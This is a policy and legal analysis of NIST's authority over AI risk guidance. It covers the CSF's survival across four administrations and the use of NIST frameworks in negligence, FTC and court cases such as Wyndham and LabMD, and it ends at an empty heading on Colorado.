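# Legal status and political steerability of NIST guidance on AI misuse and catastrophic risk

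## What NIST is and what legal force its guidance has

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards laboratory inside the US Department of Commerce. Congress created it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. Its staff maintain the national standards of measurement, sell reference materials that other laboratories use to check their instruments, and publish technical advice on subjects from fire-resistant building materials to computer security. In 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary handbook for organizations that build or use artificial intelligence. In 2024 and 2025 it issued two drafts of a narrower document, AI 800-1, on how developers can keep their most capable models from helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

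AI 800-1 brings NIST close to the question of how dangerous a model must be before its developer owes the public extra precautions. Someone has to answer that question, whether developers themselves, private standards bodies, or a government laboratory such as NIST. Whether NIST is the best choice depends a good deal on who can tell it what to write and what legal effect its guidance has.

### A laboratory under a cabinet secretary

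Congress placed NIST within the Department of Commerce and gave its functions to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through the Director of the Institute" (section 272 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). Formal power over NIST's work therefore belongs to a member of the President's cabinet. Since 2017, the section has also authorized the Secretary, again through the director, to serve as the President's principal adviser on standards policy.

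Most of the thirteen functions on the list are described with verbs such as "assist," "cooperate," "coordinate" and "advise." None of them lets NIST license, inspect or fine an AI developer, or keep its model off the market. NIST's AI testing center, CAISI, relies on the developer's agreement to examine a model before release. In a March presentation to its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed memoranda of understanding with frontier labs (the companies that build the most advanced models) as the source of that access.

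The President appoints NIST's director with the Senate's consent. Under sections 273a and 274 of the U.S. Code, the director is also an under secretary of commerce, performs the duties the Secretary requires, and reports directly to the Secretary. Those sections set no fixed term and no limit on removal, so under the ordinary constitutional rule the President can dismiss the director at any time. The director's power to publish is also modest. Section 274 allows "bulletins for public distribution" when necessary.

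The current director, Arvind Raman, was dean of engineering at Purdue University. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick swore him in on June 30, 2026 (NIST, 2026). The committee vote on Raman split nearly along party lines, 16 to 12, with every Republican in favor and most Democrats against (Manufacturing Dive, 2026). The full Senate then confirmed a package of nominees that included him by 46 to 43 (Manufacturing Dive, 2026), which is weak evidence about Raman himself because the vote also covered other people.

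### What Congress asked for on AI

Section 278h-1 of the U.S. Code sets out NIST's AI duties. Congress enacted it on January 1, 2021 as part of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. It gave NIST's director two years to produce a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI and required periodic updates. The director must collaborate with other public and private organizations, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The framework must provide standards, guidelines and best practices for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and mitigating their risks. It must also define common terms, give case studies, align with international standards where appropriate, and incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices. It cannot require anyone to use a specific technology product or service.

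The only procedural duty in the mandate for an AI framework is collaboration, which Congress left undefined. Congress set no interval for updates and required no comment period, vote, or reasons for a change. For cybersecurity, by contrast, the U.S. Code directs NIST to support standards that are "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led", obliges the director to coordinate closely and regularly with industry, and forbids any government agency from using the information companies share in that work to regulate them. The AI mandate contains none of these provisions.

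The statute is more specific about content, which restrains an administration somewhat. The common definitions must cover safety, security, robustness, privacy, fairness, bias and ethics, along with several other properties, so a president who wanted a framework that omitted bias would conflict with the statute. The list does not include misinformation, diversity programs or climate change. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to those subjects, according to a notice that now heads the web version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023).

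The list also doesn't mention catastrophic misuse or thresholds. One could argue that the duty to cover "mitigating risks" includes the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen, and a court might agree. But the language closest to that work, on safety, robustness and benchmarks for safety assurance, is in a subsection on what the director "may" support, so a director could drop the subject without breaching any explicit duty. The section also names no sum for years after fiscal 2025, though Congress authorized $64 million for it in fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025.

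### Regulations, guidance, federal standards and consensus standards

People often group four kinds of document together as "NIST standards," but the four differ in whom they bind and how hard they are to change.

A regulation binds private people and companies. An agency can issue one only if Congress has given it the power, and under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 it must normally publish a proposal, take comments and respond to the important ones. The agency must normally follow the same steps to repeal a regulation, and anyone the regulation injures can sue. Section 278h-1 gives NIST no power to regulate AI models.

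A guidance document advises the public or explains an agency's policy, but does not by itself bind anyone outside the agency. The AI RMF is one, and AI 800-1 would be one if NIST finished it. The Administrative Procedure Act generally exempts guidance from notice and comment, though presidents have at times imposed their own review. Courts usually review only agency actions that have legal consequences, so a developer or campaign group that objected to an edit would struggle to challenge it in court.

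A Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) is the only kind of document NIST writes that can bind by its own terms, and it binds the government. NIST develops the text and recommends how far it should be compulsory, and the Secretary of Commerce decides under section 11331 of the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. For example, FIPS 200 sets minimum security requirements for federal information systems, and NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 200* (2006) declared it "compulsory and binding on federal agencies". NIST's *FIPS General Information* explains that agencies have no statutory power to waive a mandatory FIPS. The standards apply to contractors who run systems on an agency's behalf, but not to national security systems or to what a private company does with its own models.

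A voluntary consensus standard is one adopted by general agreement in a body, usually private, that anyone with an interest can join. In a 1996 law (printed in the U.S. Code as a note to section 272), Congress told federal agencies to use such standards where they can. An agency that chooses something else must send its reasons to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management.

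The law protects binding federal standards (FIPS) against political change much better than it protects the voluntary AI RMF. Under the U.S. Code, the President may disapprove or modify a FIPS, but cannot delegate the decision and must have notice of it published promptly in the Federal Register. NIST's own process for withdrawing a FIPS is slower. NIST's *Procedures for Developing FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards) Publications* provides for a published notice with reasons, a comment period of typically 30 to 90 days, the Secretary's approval, and a further notice summarizing the comments. The statute contains no comparable requirements for the AI RMF. Having fewer procedural safeguards makes some sense for a voluntary text, but less once other institutions start treating it as mandatory.

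### NIST's process against the government's own criteria

In Circular A-119, its instruction to agencies on using and helping to write standards, OMB (2016) defines a fair standards process by listing five attributes of a voluntary consensus standards body. NIST's record on the AI RMF matches some of these attributes better than others.

| Attribute | What OMB means by it | NIST's AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
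| Openness | Interested parties can take part on equal terms, through transparent procedures | Largely present |
| Balance | A broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating the decision | Broad participation, but NIST alone decides |
| Due process | Public procedures, notice, time to review drafts, access to others' objections, impartial resolution of conflicts | Notice and time to comment; no impartial referee |
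| Appeals | Impartial handling of procedural complaints | Absent |
| Consensus | General agreement, though not necessarily unanimity | Sought informally, never required |

NIST does well on openness. According to its framework, NIST issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework is free to read, unlike many private standards.

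The problem is that NIST hears from industry, users, academics and public-interest groups but does not share the decision with them. In a consensus body, these groups decide together, and the rules keep any one of them from taking over. NIST does not have to adopt a comment even if every other commenter agrees with it, and a commenter who thinks NIST ignored the procedure has no impartial body to complain to. The lack of a consensus requirement matters most for later changes, because a consensus body needs general agreement to cut a passage its members agreed on, while NIST can revise its text on instruction.

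This does not make the AI RMF improper. It falls between OMB's categories, since it is not a "government-unique standard" either. OMB defines that as a standard the government develops for its own use, and NIST wrote the framework for everybody. Consensus bodies also have weaknesses as a source of democratic legitimacy. OMB warns that fees and modes of participation can keep out small firms, public-interest groups and the general public, and in a field where a few companies hold most of the expertise, "balance" may be hard to achieve whatever the rules provide. The circular also allows an agency to develop a standard using the same process principles where no suitable consensus standard exists. NIST could in principle adopt an appeals procedure and a balanced drafting committee for its AI guidance, which Section 278h-1 neither requires nor prevents.

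### How voluntary text acquires force

Voluntary NIST guidance can become a practical obligation in several ways. Procurement is the most direct. In September 2022 OMB told agencies to obtain a statement of compliance with NIST's Secure Software Development Framework from software producers before using their products, which made following the guidance a condition of selling software to the federal government (Mondaq, *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*). Private buyers can do the same on a smaller scale by writing a NIST framework into their contracts. Statutes can also cite the guidance. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state legislatures pointing AI developers and deployers to the AI RMF, and a 2026 House bill from Lieu, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, would make the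 framework mandatory for those agencies. Finally, a court or enforcement agency deciding whether a company took reasonable care, meaning the level of caution the law expects, can consider whether the company followed well-known guidance.

Legal force that comes from outside NIST can also disappear without any change to NIST's text. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes how OMB rescinded the software requirement in early 2026, making a framework that had been mandatory for agencies one resource among several. A legal duty can also change when NIST revises its text. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) defined the framework as the current NIST document "or any successor document". Under wording like that, NIST changes the duty whenever it rewrites the document, without a new vote in Congress. Legislators can avoid this by citing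 a fixed version, but then the law keeps referring to a 2023 document as the technology changes.

### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model is supposed to face extra safeguards, review or limits. Setting one involves four steps that call for different kinds of authority: choosing a harm, devising a test for the ability that would contribute to it, setting a cutoff on the test's scale, and deciding what happens when a model crosses it.

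In a hypothetical test of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, evaluators give 400 novices a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Of the 200 who work with the model, 25% succeed, compared with 10% of the 200 who work without it. The model's measured contribution is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 8 to 22. The model is over the threshold if the threshold is 5 points. If it is 10 or 20, the answer depends on whether the developer or the public should bear the uncertainty. Further measurement cannot determine where the threshold ought to be, because that depends on how bad the harm is, how much good the model does, and how much risk people should have to accept for that good.

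NIST's traditional authority is in measurement. In Circular A-119, OMB tells agencies that standards for units and test methods, where these are primarily empirical, ordinarily need less scrutiny than "standards that embody factors that are less objective". A capability threshold combines a measurement with a less objective judgment about where to draw the line. NIST's reputation for careful measurement can easily lend credibility to that judgment, on which it has no special standing.

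### The case for agency status and the case against

Those who favor NIST as a source of thresholds can point to several advantages. The President who nominates its director and the senators who confirm the nominee answer to voters, unlike AI companies' safety teams. Section 278i of the U.S. Code requires the director to keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" of NIST's activities. NIST has no model to sell. It has its own evaluators and, according to its March presentation, can draw on expertise from other agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, through a CAISI-led task force. It also asks the public for comment, as it did with the AI RMF, whereas a company can change its own threshold the week before a launch without consulting anyone.

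The case against starts from the same organization chart. The President can dismiss the director, the Secretary directs the director's work, and no statute requires either of them to consult anyone before changing a voluntary text. There is evidence that this control extends to NIST's agenda. NIST told its advisers that the 2025 Action Plan names it in more than 25 actions, and it listed a revised AI RMF among the products it would write "to advance Administration priorities". This comes from a slide about plans, and executive agencies ordinarily follow the elected administration's priorities. It is not evidence that anyone altered a test result, but it does suggest that a threshold with NIST's name on it would last only as long as the administration wanted it to, unless something outside NIST kept it in place.

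The two sides are largely describing the same fact, that a director whom the President can remove is both accountable and exposed to political pressure. They disagree about which decisions should follow elections. There is a strong case that elections should decide where the line is set. A president who publicly moves it from 10 points to 20 and gives reasons has made a choice about acceptable risk that opponents can attack and a successor can reverse. There is almost no case for letting elections decide the measurement, because an official who leaves the line at 10 and presses the laboratory to report a 9 has falsified a finding.

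An administration has a good deal of discretion over which harms NIST tests for, which tests it funds and whether it publishes at all. It can use that discretion to remove a threshold without changing any test results, and very little in section 278h-1 would stop it.

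## The Cybersecurity Framework across four administrations, 2013 to 2026

NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) has lasted through three changes of president. It helps organizations decide how to protect their computer systems and how to respond to break-ins. Barack Obama ordered NIST to write it in 2013, and Donald Trump made federal agencies use it in 2017. In 2024, under Joe Biden, NIST published the framework's largest revision, and it was still issuing companion guides in the autumn of 2026, during Trump's second term. People who want NIST to write AI thresholds can cite this history as evidence that its guidance doesn't have to change with each election, though how far the comparison holds depends on why the CSF lasted.

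### From a failed bill to a statute

In 2012 a bill on security standards for critical infrastructure (power grids, water systems, banks and other essential services) stalled in the Senate, partly because business groups feared its voluntary standards would become regulation in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House turned to an executive order because Congress had not enacted legislation on the issue. Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on February 12, 2013.

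Section 7 of the order (*Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, Federal Register, 2013) gave NIST's director 240 days to publish a preliminary framework and a year to publish the final one. The director had to hold "an open public review and comment process", consult infrastructure owners and other agencies, and use voluntary consensus standards as far as possible. Congress later required less procedure for the AI RMF. NIST released version 1.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework exactly a year after the order, on February 12, 2014 (Foley & Lardner, *Congressional Action Supports Improvement of Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure and Beyond*).

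NIST could not compel anyone to use the CSF, but Obama's order also told other agencies to examine whether they could. Agencies that regulate critical infrastructure had to review the preliminary text and tell the President whether they had clear authority to base requirements on it. If they found existing rules too weak, they had to propose action within 90 days of the final version. The order separately asked defense and procurement officials whether government contracts should include security standards.

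Congress gave the work a statutory basis in the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which both chambers passed on December 11, 2014, and Obama signed a week later (Hoar 2014, *Congress Confirms NIST's Role in Cybersecurity*). Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, and LegiScan's *US SB1353* (2014) classifies the bill as bipartisan. The Act created NIST's ongoing statutory duty to support voluntary, industry-led cybersecurity standards. It gives no agency new regulatory authority and bars NIST's director from prescribing particular products or designs (U.S. Congress 2014, *Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014*).

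The Act wrote NIST's mission into law, which Security Magazine argued limited what later administrations could alter. It protects the mission more than the text of the CSF, because the duty Congress added does not mention the CSF by name. A president could have NIST withdraw the CSF and write different voluntary standards, as long as they met the Act's requirements, such as including methods to protect privacy and civil liberties. Congress also authorized no new money, so an administration could let the CSF become outdated by moving its staff to other work.

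The Act also requires the director to coordinate with industry and to consult other agencies, state and local governments, foreign governments and international organizations. The list does not include public-interest groups or the general public. Obama's order had required open comment, but a president can revoke an executive order.

### What the CSF asks of an organization

The core of the CSF is a list of security outcomes, which version 2.0 groups under six functions. Govern covers strategy, responsibilities and oversight by senior managers. Identify covers knowing which systems and data the organization has and what threatens them. Protect covers safeguards such as access controls and staff training, and Detect covers finding attacks. Respond covers containing the damage, and Recover covers restoring normal service.

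An organization uses the list by writing a "current profile" of the outcomes it achieves now and a "target profile" of those it wants, then planning how to close the gap. Suppose a small water utility decides it must be able to restore its pump controls within four hours of an attack. It runs a drill, finds that the job takes two days, and buys backup equipment. The utility considered recovery because the CSF lists it, but it chose the four-hour limit itself. NIST sets no maximum recovery time or minimum score. It describes four "tiers" of increasingly rigorous risk management and lets each organization choose its own.

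| Version | Published | Main changes | How NIST consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2014, under Obama | Five functions, aimed at critical infrastructure | Workshops and comments on a preliminary version |
| 1.1 | April 2018, under Trump | More on suppliers, identity checks and self-assessment | Two public drafts in 2017 |
| 2.0 | February 2024, under Biden | Govern added as a sixth function; scope widened to all organizations | Request for information in 2022, then a concept paper and a draft in 2023 |

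No executive order specified what NIST should change in version 1.1 or 2.0. NIST revised the text under its standing duties in the 2013 order and the 2014 Act, drawing on comments from users. It published the first draft of version 1.1 under Obama, ten days before Trump's first inauguration, and finished the version under Trump's appointees. That draft had a section on measuring and demonstrating security. After comments, NIST rewrote the section as advice on self-assessment, which made it harder for outsiders to use the CSF to judge an organization's security.

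### Trump's 2017 mandate

On May 11, 2017, Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which changed the CSF's legal status without changing its text. The order, the White House's *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Networks and Critical Infrastructure* (2017), required each agency head to use the CSF "or any successor document" to manage the agency's cybersecurity risk. The requirement took effect immediately, without public comment, and the Federal Register published it five days later. Because it covered successor documents, it applied to version 2.0 when NIST published it.

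Within 90 days, each agency head had to report which risks the agency had reduced, which it had accepted, and why. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the director of OMB then judged whether those choices were "appropriate and sufficient". NIST supplied the common format, but officials outside NIST decided how much risk was acceptable.

Trump issued an executive order making his predecessor's framework mandatory for federal agencies, though he could have dropped it. The White House said at the time that he was holding government to the same high standards it recommended to private industry. The Congressional Research Service found that the order's proposals echoed those of the Obama administration and recent bills in Congress. But a later president could cancel the mandate with another order, and federal agencies would have little say.

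### The orders of 2025 and 2026

In his last week in office, Biden tried to make minimum cybersecurity practices mandatory for federal contractors, whereas the CSF lets each organization choose its own target. Executive Order 14144, issued on January 16, 2025, gave NIST 240 days to identify those practices after seeking input from industry, academia and others. Procurement officials were then to change federal contracting rules to require contractors to follow the applicable ones.

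Trump removed the plan on June 6, 2025, about three months before NIST's deadline. His Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), replaced the section of Biden's order that contained it. The new section kept a plan for security labels on consumer devices and a pilot project on machine-readable rules, but left out the minimum practices and the contractor requirement. Among other drafting tasks, Trump told NIST to update its main catalog of security controls with advice on how to install software patches safely. The President can therefore steer the content of NIST's cybersecurity guidance, though here he steered it toward a technical subject on which the parties don't disagree.

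Observers read the order differently. Leiserson (2025), in *Rapid Reaction*, stressed continuity between administrations, noting that Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy explicitly built on Trump's from 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) instead describes a shift, because earlier administrations had gathered cybersecurity duties at the federal level and this order moved some to industry and removed others. Leiserson's account better fits the CSF's history, but the Congressional Research Service's better fits what happened to the minimum practices.

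In March 2026 the Trump administration released a seven-page cyber strategy that relied more on the private sector and promised what Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026) called a "common-sense approach" to regulation. The same day, Trump signed an order on cybercrime, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (Federal Register, 2026), which mentions neither NIST nor the CSF. An August order gave the Department of Energy authority to remove foreign-sourced equipment from the power grid, according to Kovacs's *Trump Order Aims to Block Foreign Backdoors in US Power Grid Gear* (2026). Such authority protects infrastructure much more directly than voluntary guidance does.

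NIST's technical standards had a larger part in the June 22, 2026, order on encryption that a quantum computer could not break. The order (Federal Register, 2026) directs OMB to require civilian agencies to move their most important systems to such encryption by the end of 2030 for key exchange and the end of 2031 for digital signatures. Procurement officials must also propose a rule requiring certain contractors to comply with NIST's binding federal standards (FIPS) by the end of 2030.

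The June 2025 order, the March 2026 cybercrime order and the June 22 encryption order do not mention the CSF or revoke Trump's 2017 mandate. This is only weak evidence that the administration supports the CSF, but it suggests that the administration saw no need to change it while rewriting its predecessor's cybersecurity policy.

NIST's staff meanwhile kept building on version 2.0. In August 2026 NIST published a draft guide to using generative AI for CSF work, with sample prompts and simulated files from a fictitious company, and took comments until October 15 (Vance, 2026, *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*). On October 22 it published a draft revision of its advice on including technology risk in a company's overall risk planning. That draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), is organized around version 2.0's six functions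 and gives particular weight to Govern. Neither document changes the CSF, but NIST would have little reason to write them if it expected to abandon version 2.0.

### How many organizations use it

Despite the framework's reputation, it is hard to establish how widely it has been adopted. The 2014 Act required Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study how far each infrastructure sector had adopted the voluntary standards, why sectors had or had not adopted them, and whether the standards had worked. In 2022, eight years after version 1.0, GAO reported that the responsible federal agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of the 16 sectors.

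In 2016 Dimensional Research surveyed more than 300 US information technology and security professionals for Tenable, which sells security software. About 29% said their organizations used the CSF, compared with 47% for the payment card industry's security standard. These figures deserve some caution because Tenable had a commercial interest in the subject, and a respondent could count as a user whether the organization had rebuilt its security program around the CSF or consulted it once. The survey also predates Trump's mandate and both revisions of the CSF.

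There is better evidence that institutions worked to adapt the CSF. The Department of Energy's *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity (EO 13636)* describes how the department worked with energy companies on guidance for applying the framework in their sector. Such work gives people a reason to want the framework to stay recognizable, but it doesn't measure how many energy companies became more secure.

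### Why the CSF lasted

The 2014 Act explains only part of the CSF's continuity across administrations. It would have obstructed a president who wanted to end NIST's work on voluntary cybersecurity standards, but no president is known to have tried. Nor does it explain why Trump made the CSF mandatory for agencies in 2017, which the Act did not require. The Act probably helped more by giving NIST standing authority to revise the text, so versions 1.1 and 2.0 did not depend on a new presidential order.

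Low partisan interest clearly helped the CSF, but it was partly a result of the CSF's design. Cybersecurity standards were contentious enough in 2012 to help defeat a bill. They became less contentious once Obama and Congress had settled that NIST's standards would be voluntary and that industry would help write them. A more demanding document on the same subject might have met more opposition.

Companies had their own reasons to want the CSF. A bank that follows it protects its own money and systems, and can use the same vocabulary with suppliers, auditors and its board. In 2024 the federal banking regulators gave banks another reason when they announced that they would retire their own cybersecurity self-assessment tool and named CSF 2.0 among the alternatives. The Federal Trade Commission and some courts also look to NIST's frameworks when they judge a company's security. Each of these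 uses makes the CSF harder to abandon, but most developed after it was well established, so they explain its later persistence better than its survival in 2017.

The role of insurers is less clear. They often ask applicants about particular controls, such as backups or multi-factor login, and a company can answer those questions without having read the CSF.

The CSF may also have lasted because it draws no fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. Biden's minimum cybersecurity practices, also assigned to NIST, would have set a floor, but the plan lasted less than five months, while the CSF continued. The comparison is imperfect because Biden issued his order days before leaving office, the minimum practices had no statute behind them, and the contractor requirement would have imposed costs that the voluntary CSF does not.

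The encryption order also shows that firm requirements can do well under an administration that generally prefers lighter regulation. In June 2025 Trump cut back Biden's instructions to agencies on quantum-resistant encryption, but a year later he imposed his own requirements with deadlines. Whether an encryption method resists known attacks is largely a technical question, and no party wants China to be able to read federal files. A firm requirement is probably easier to sustain when people already agree on the danger and most of the cost falls on the government and its suppliers. The CSF does not settle how much risk one group may impose on another, which is a harder decision.

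In 2013 Obama assigned a decision of that kind to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who had to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably cause "catastrophic regional or national effects". The department notified the owners confidentially, and they could ask it to reconsider. NIST wrote the general guidance but did not decide which infrastructure met that threshold. If it had, the CSF would have faced much more opposition.

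The CSF case alone cannot separate these explanations because nearly all of them applied at once. The framework's design seems to have mattered most, because it made the bipartisan statute easier to pass, gave companies little to oppose, and let each president decide how much compulsion to add from outside the framework.

### What carries over to AI guidance

The comparison with the CSF works fairly well for the AI RMF, which is also voluntary and lets organizations choose how much risk to tolerate. Its statutory basis is stronger in one respect, because Congress specifically asked for an AI framework, whereas the 2014 Act does not name the CSF. Banks, hospitals and software companies that use AI need a shared vocabulary for it, much as they did for cybersecurity. This evidence suggests that the AI RMF would survive a change of administration as a document, perhaps with edits. It has so far,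 though the Trump administration ordered NIST to revise it in 2025.

Someone hopeful about AI 800-1 could extend the argument by suggesting that NIST publish test methods, definitions and a standard format. Each developer could use them to state its own capability thresholds, much as the water utility chose its own four-hour limit, and outsiders could then compare companies' promises. On this view, an administration would have little reason to attack a reporting format, and the CSF shows that such a format can spread without being legally required.

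This arrangement lasts because it doesn't have NIST set the threshold, which many people want it to do. A developer could choose a very permissive threshold and still fill in the form perfectly. If NIST set the threshold, the CSF would no longer be much of a precedent, because NIST would be telling a company that its product is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards.

The incentives also differ. A water utility that improves its defenses avoids much of the damage from its own next breach. When an AI developer restricts a model that could help someone make a pathogen, it loses customers and revenue, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Developers may still want a federal threshold, for instance to avoid fifty different state rules or to stop a careless rival from undercutting them. But they would have a strong interest in where it is set, and there are few enough of them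 that each could lobby on the details.

AI guidance lacks some of the CSF's other advantages. The political parties already disagree about what belongs in the AI RMF, and Congress has not clearly told NIST to write about catastrophic misuse. NIST took four years to get from version 1.0 of the CSF to 1.1, and almost six more to reach 2.0. Developers now release frontier models every few months, so NIST would have to revise a threshold far more often to keep it useful, and each revision would give officials another chance to intervene.

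Trump's AI order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed a division of labor rather like Obama's in 2013. It calls for a benchmarking process to decide when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), from ANSI, the institute that coordinates private standards bodies in the United States, lists NIST among the agencies to be consulted on that process. Presidents of both parties have now trusted NIST with general guidance on managing risk, but neither Obama nor Trump left it to NIST to draw the line between ordinary and catastrophic danger.

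## How the FTC, courts and state laws use NIST frameworks to judge reasonable care

People who sue a company over leaked customer data or harm caused by its chatbot can show a jury the CSF or the AI RMF as a description of what careful companies do. An official who edits NIST's guidance may therefore change who wins a lawsuit.

### Guidance as evidence of care

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show, among other things, that the defendant took less than reasonable care. This is much easier when a company has broken a binding safety rule, because many states count it as careless for that reason alone, and the argument moves on to whether the breach caused the injury. When the guidance is voluntary, the injured person's expert has to testify that it reflects good practice and that the company did less. The company's expert explains why its own approach was sensible, and the jury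 decides how much the guidance should count.

Fryc cites two rulings on this point. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a South Carolina appeals court called industry standards "often highly probative when defining a standard of care". The case is a fairly close analogy to NIST guidance. After a child fell from a school's monkey bars, the family wanted the jury to hear about playground guidelines from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency. The school district had no legal duty to follow the guidelines, but the appeals court held that the jury should have heard about them. In *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012), a federal court in Florida accepted advisory guidelines as evidence of the standard of care, though "not conclusive" evidence.

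A company that follows the guidance can still lose in court. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost barges in a storm that its crews would have heard about if the tugs had carried working radios. A federal appeals court held the company responsible even though radios weren't yet standard on tugs, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. Fryc gives similar examples involving punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. Following industry standards usually helps a company show good faith, but it did not protect a manufacturer that resisted safer designs to save money, or a company that knew about a remaining risk and neither warned customers nor fixed it. The failure to warn is especially relevant to AI developers, whose own tests may reveal dangers that no published framework mentions.

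Fryc also writes that courts already use the AI RMF to define the standard of care, but the rulings cited concern older standards in other industries. The claim is reasonable as a prediction, since nothing about the AI RMF would make it less admissible than playground guidelines. Lawyers for data-breach victims already routinely allege that a company fell short of the CSF, though many of these cases settle before anyone decides what the CSF called for or whether the company did it.

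### The FTC's 2016 statement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Companies often asked its staff whether following the CSF was enough to satisfy the agency. The FTC (2016) replied in a staff blog post that there was "really no such thing as 'complying with the Framework'", because the CSF has no specific requirements. The FTC judges whether a company's security was reasonable given the amount and sensitivity of its data, the size and complexity of its business, and the cost of available tools.

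The staff did find that the CSF was "fully consistent" with the FTC's approach, and they matched the CSF's five functions at the time to cases the agency had already brought. Under Protect, they discussed a complaint alleging that Twitter had given almost all its employees administrative control of its system. Under Detect, they described Dave & Buster's, a restaurant chain that allegedly had no intrusion detection system and did not monitor its logs. Under Recover, they used an order requiring Oracle to tell consumers about security problems in its Java software.

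The FTC had been bringing these cases since 2001, well before the CSF existed, so its idea of reasonable security did not come from NIST. This provides some protection against political editing. If an administration had NIST delete the advice on monitoring logs, the FTC could still cite its own past cases to argue that a company that never looked at its logs was careless. But the FTC's post is also guidance, even less formal than the CSF, and the FTC could withdraw it without asking for comments.

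### *Wyndham*: liability without a specific rule

The hotel company Wyndham challenged whether the FTC could enforce a general standard of reasonableness. According to the FTC's complaint, hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card information from more than 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The complaint alleged basic failures, such as letting hotels store card details in readable text. At one hotel, it said, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's maker. It also alleged that Wyndham did not check its network after the first attack for the same malicious software, and that hackers used similar methods again.

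The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, and the company argued that the agency had no authority over cybersecurity and had not given fair notice of the practices it required. The Third Circuit rejected both arguments in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). The law firm Cooley (2015) explained that the FTC could bring such cases without first issuing regulations on acceptable security. The court held that Wyndham was "not entitled to know with ascertainable certainty" what standards the FTC expected (Orrick, *Third Circuit to Wyndham*, 2015). It was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could violate the statute.

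The Federal Trade Commission Act sets a loose test for unfairness. A practice can be unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A company is expected to infer specific security requirements from this general test, such as not using "micros" as a password.

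The attacks came several years before the first CSF, so the decision is not directly about NIST's text. But the judges also cited a 2007 guidebook in which the FTC had advised businesses against many of the practices in the complaint. Although the guidebook was not presented as binding, it helped show that Wyndham had been warned. A court could use a NIST framework in the same way. However, the case was at an early stage, so the judges had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, and they never decided whether Wyndham's security was in fact unfair.

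### *LabMD*: an order has to be specific

The FTC did worse against LabMD, a medical testing company. In 2005 a LabMD billing manager installed a file-sharing program that exposed a file that included the Social Security numbers and medical information of 9,300 people, according to the National Law Review. A data security firm found the file and told LabMD, hoping to be hired.

An administrative judge at the FTC sided with LabMD, holding that the agency had to prove that weak security had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. The FTC's commissioners reversed the decision. According to Paul Hastings, a law firm, they reasoned that a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large, even if its probability is low. They ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security program.

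In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. According to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair, but held that the FTC could not enforce the order because it did not direct LabMD to stop any unfair act or practice. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes the judges as saying that the order demanded a complete overhaul and "says precious little about how this is to be accomplished".

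The court objected because a company that disobeys such an order can face penalties, so a judge has to be able to tell whether it has disobeyed. According to the National Law Review, the order required a risk assessment, safeguards against the risks that LabMD identified, oversight of vendors, and adjustments after testing. These requirements closely match the recommendations in the CSF and the AI RMF. An order that simply required an AI developer to "implement the AI RMF" would probably fail for the same reason, at least in the Eleventh Circuit.

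*Wyndham* and *LabMD* are compatible. A general framework can help show that a company was careless when there are particular past failures to compare with it. It is much less useful for specifying what a company must do next, which is the main purpose of a capability threshold.

### Colorado's references to the AI RMF

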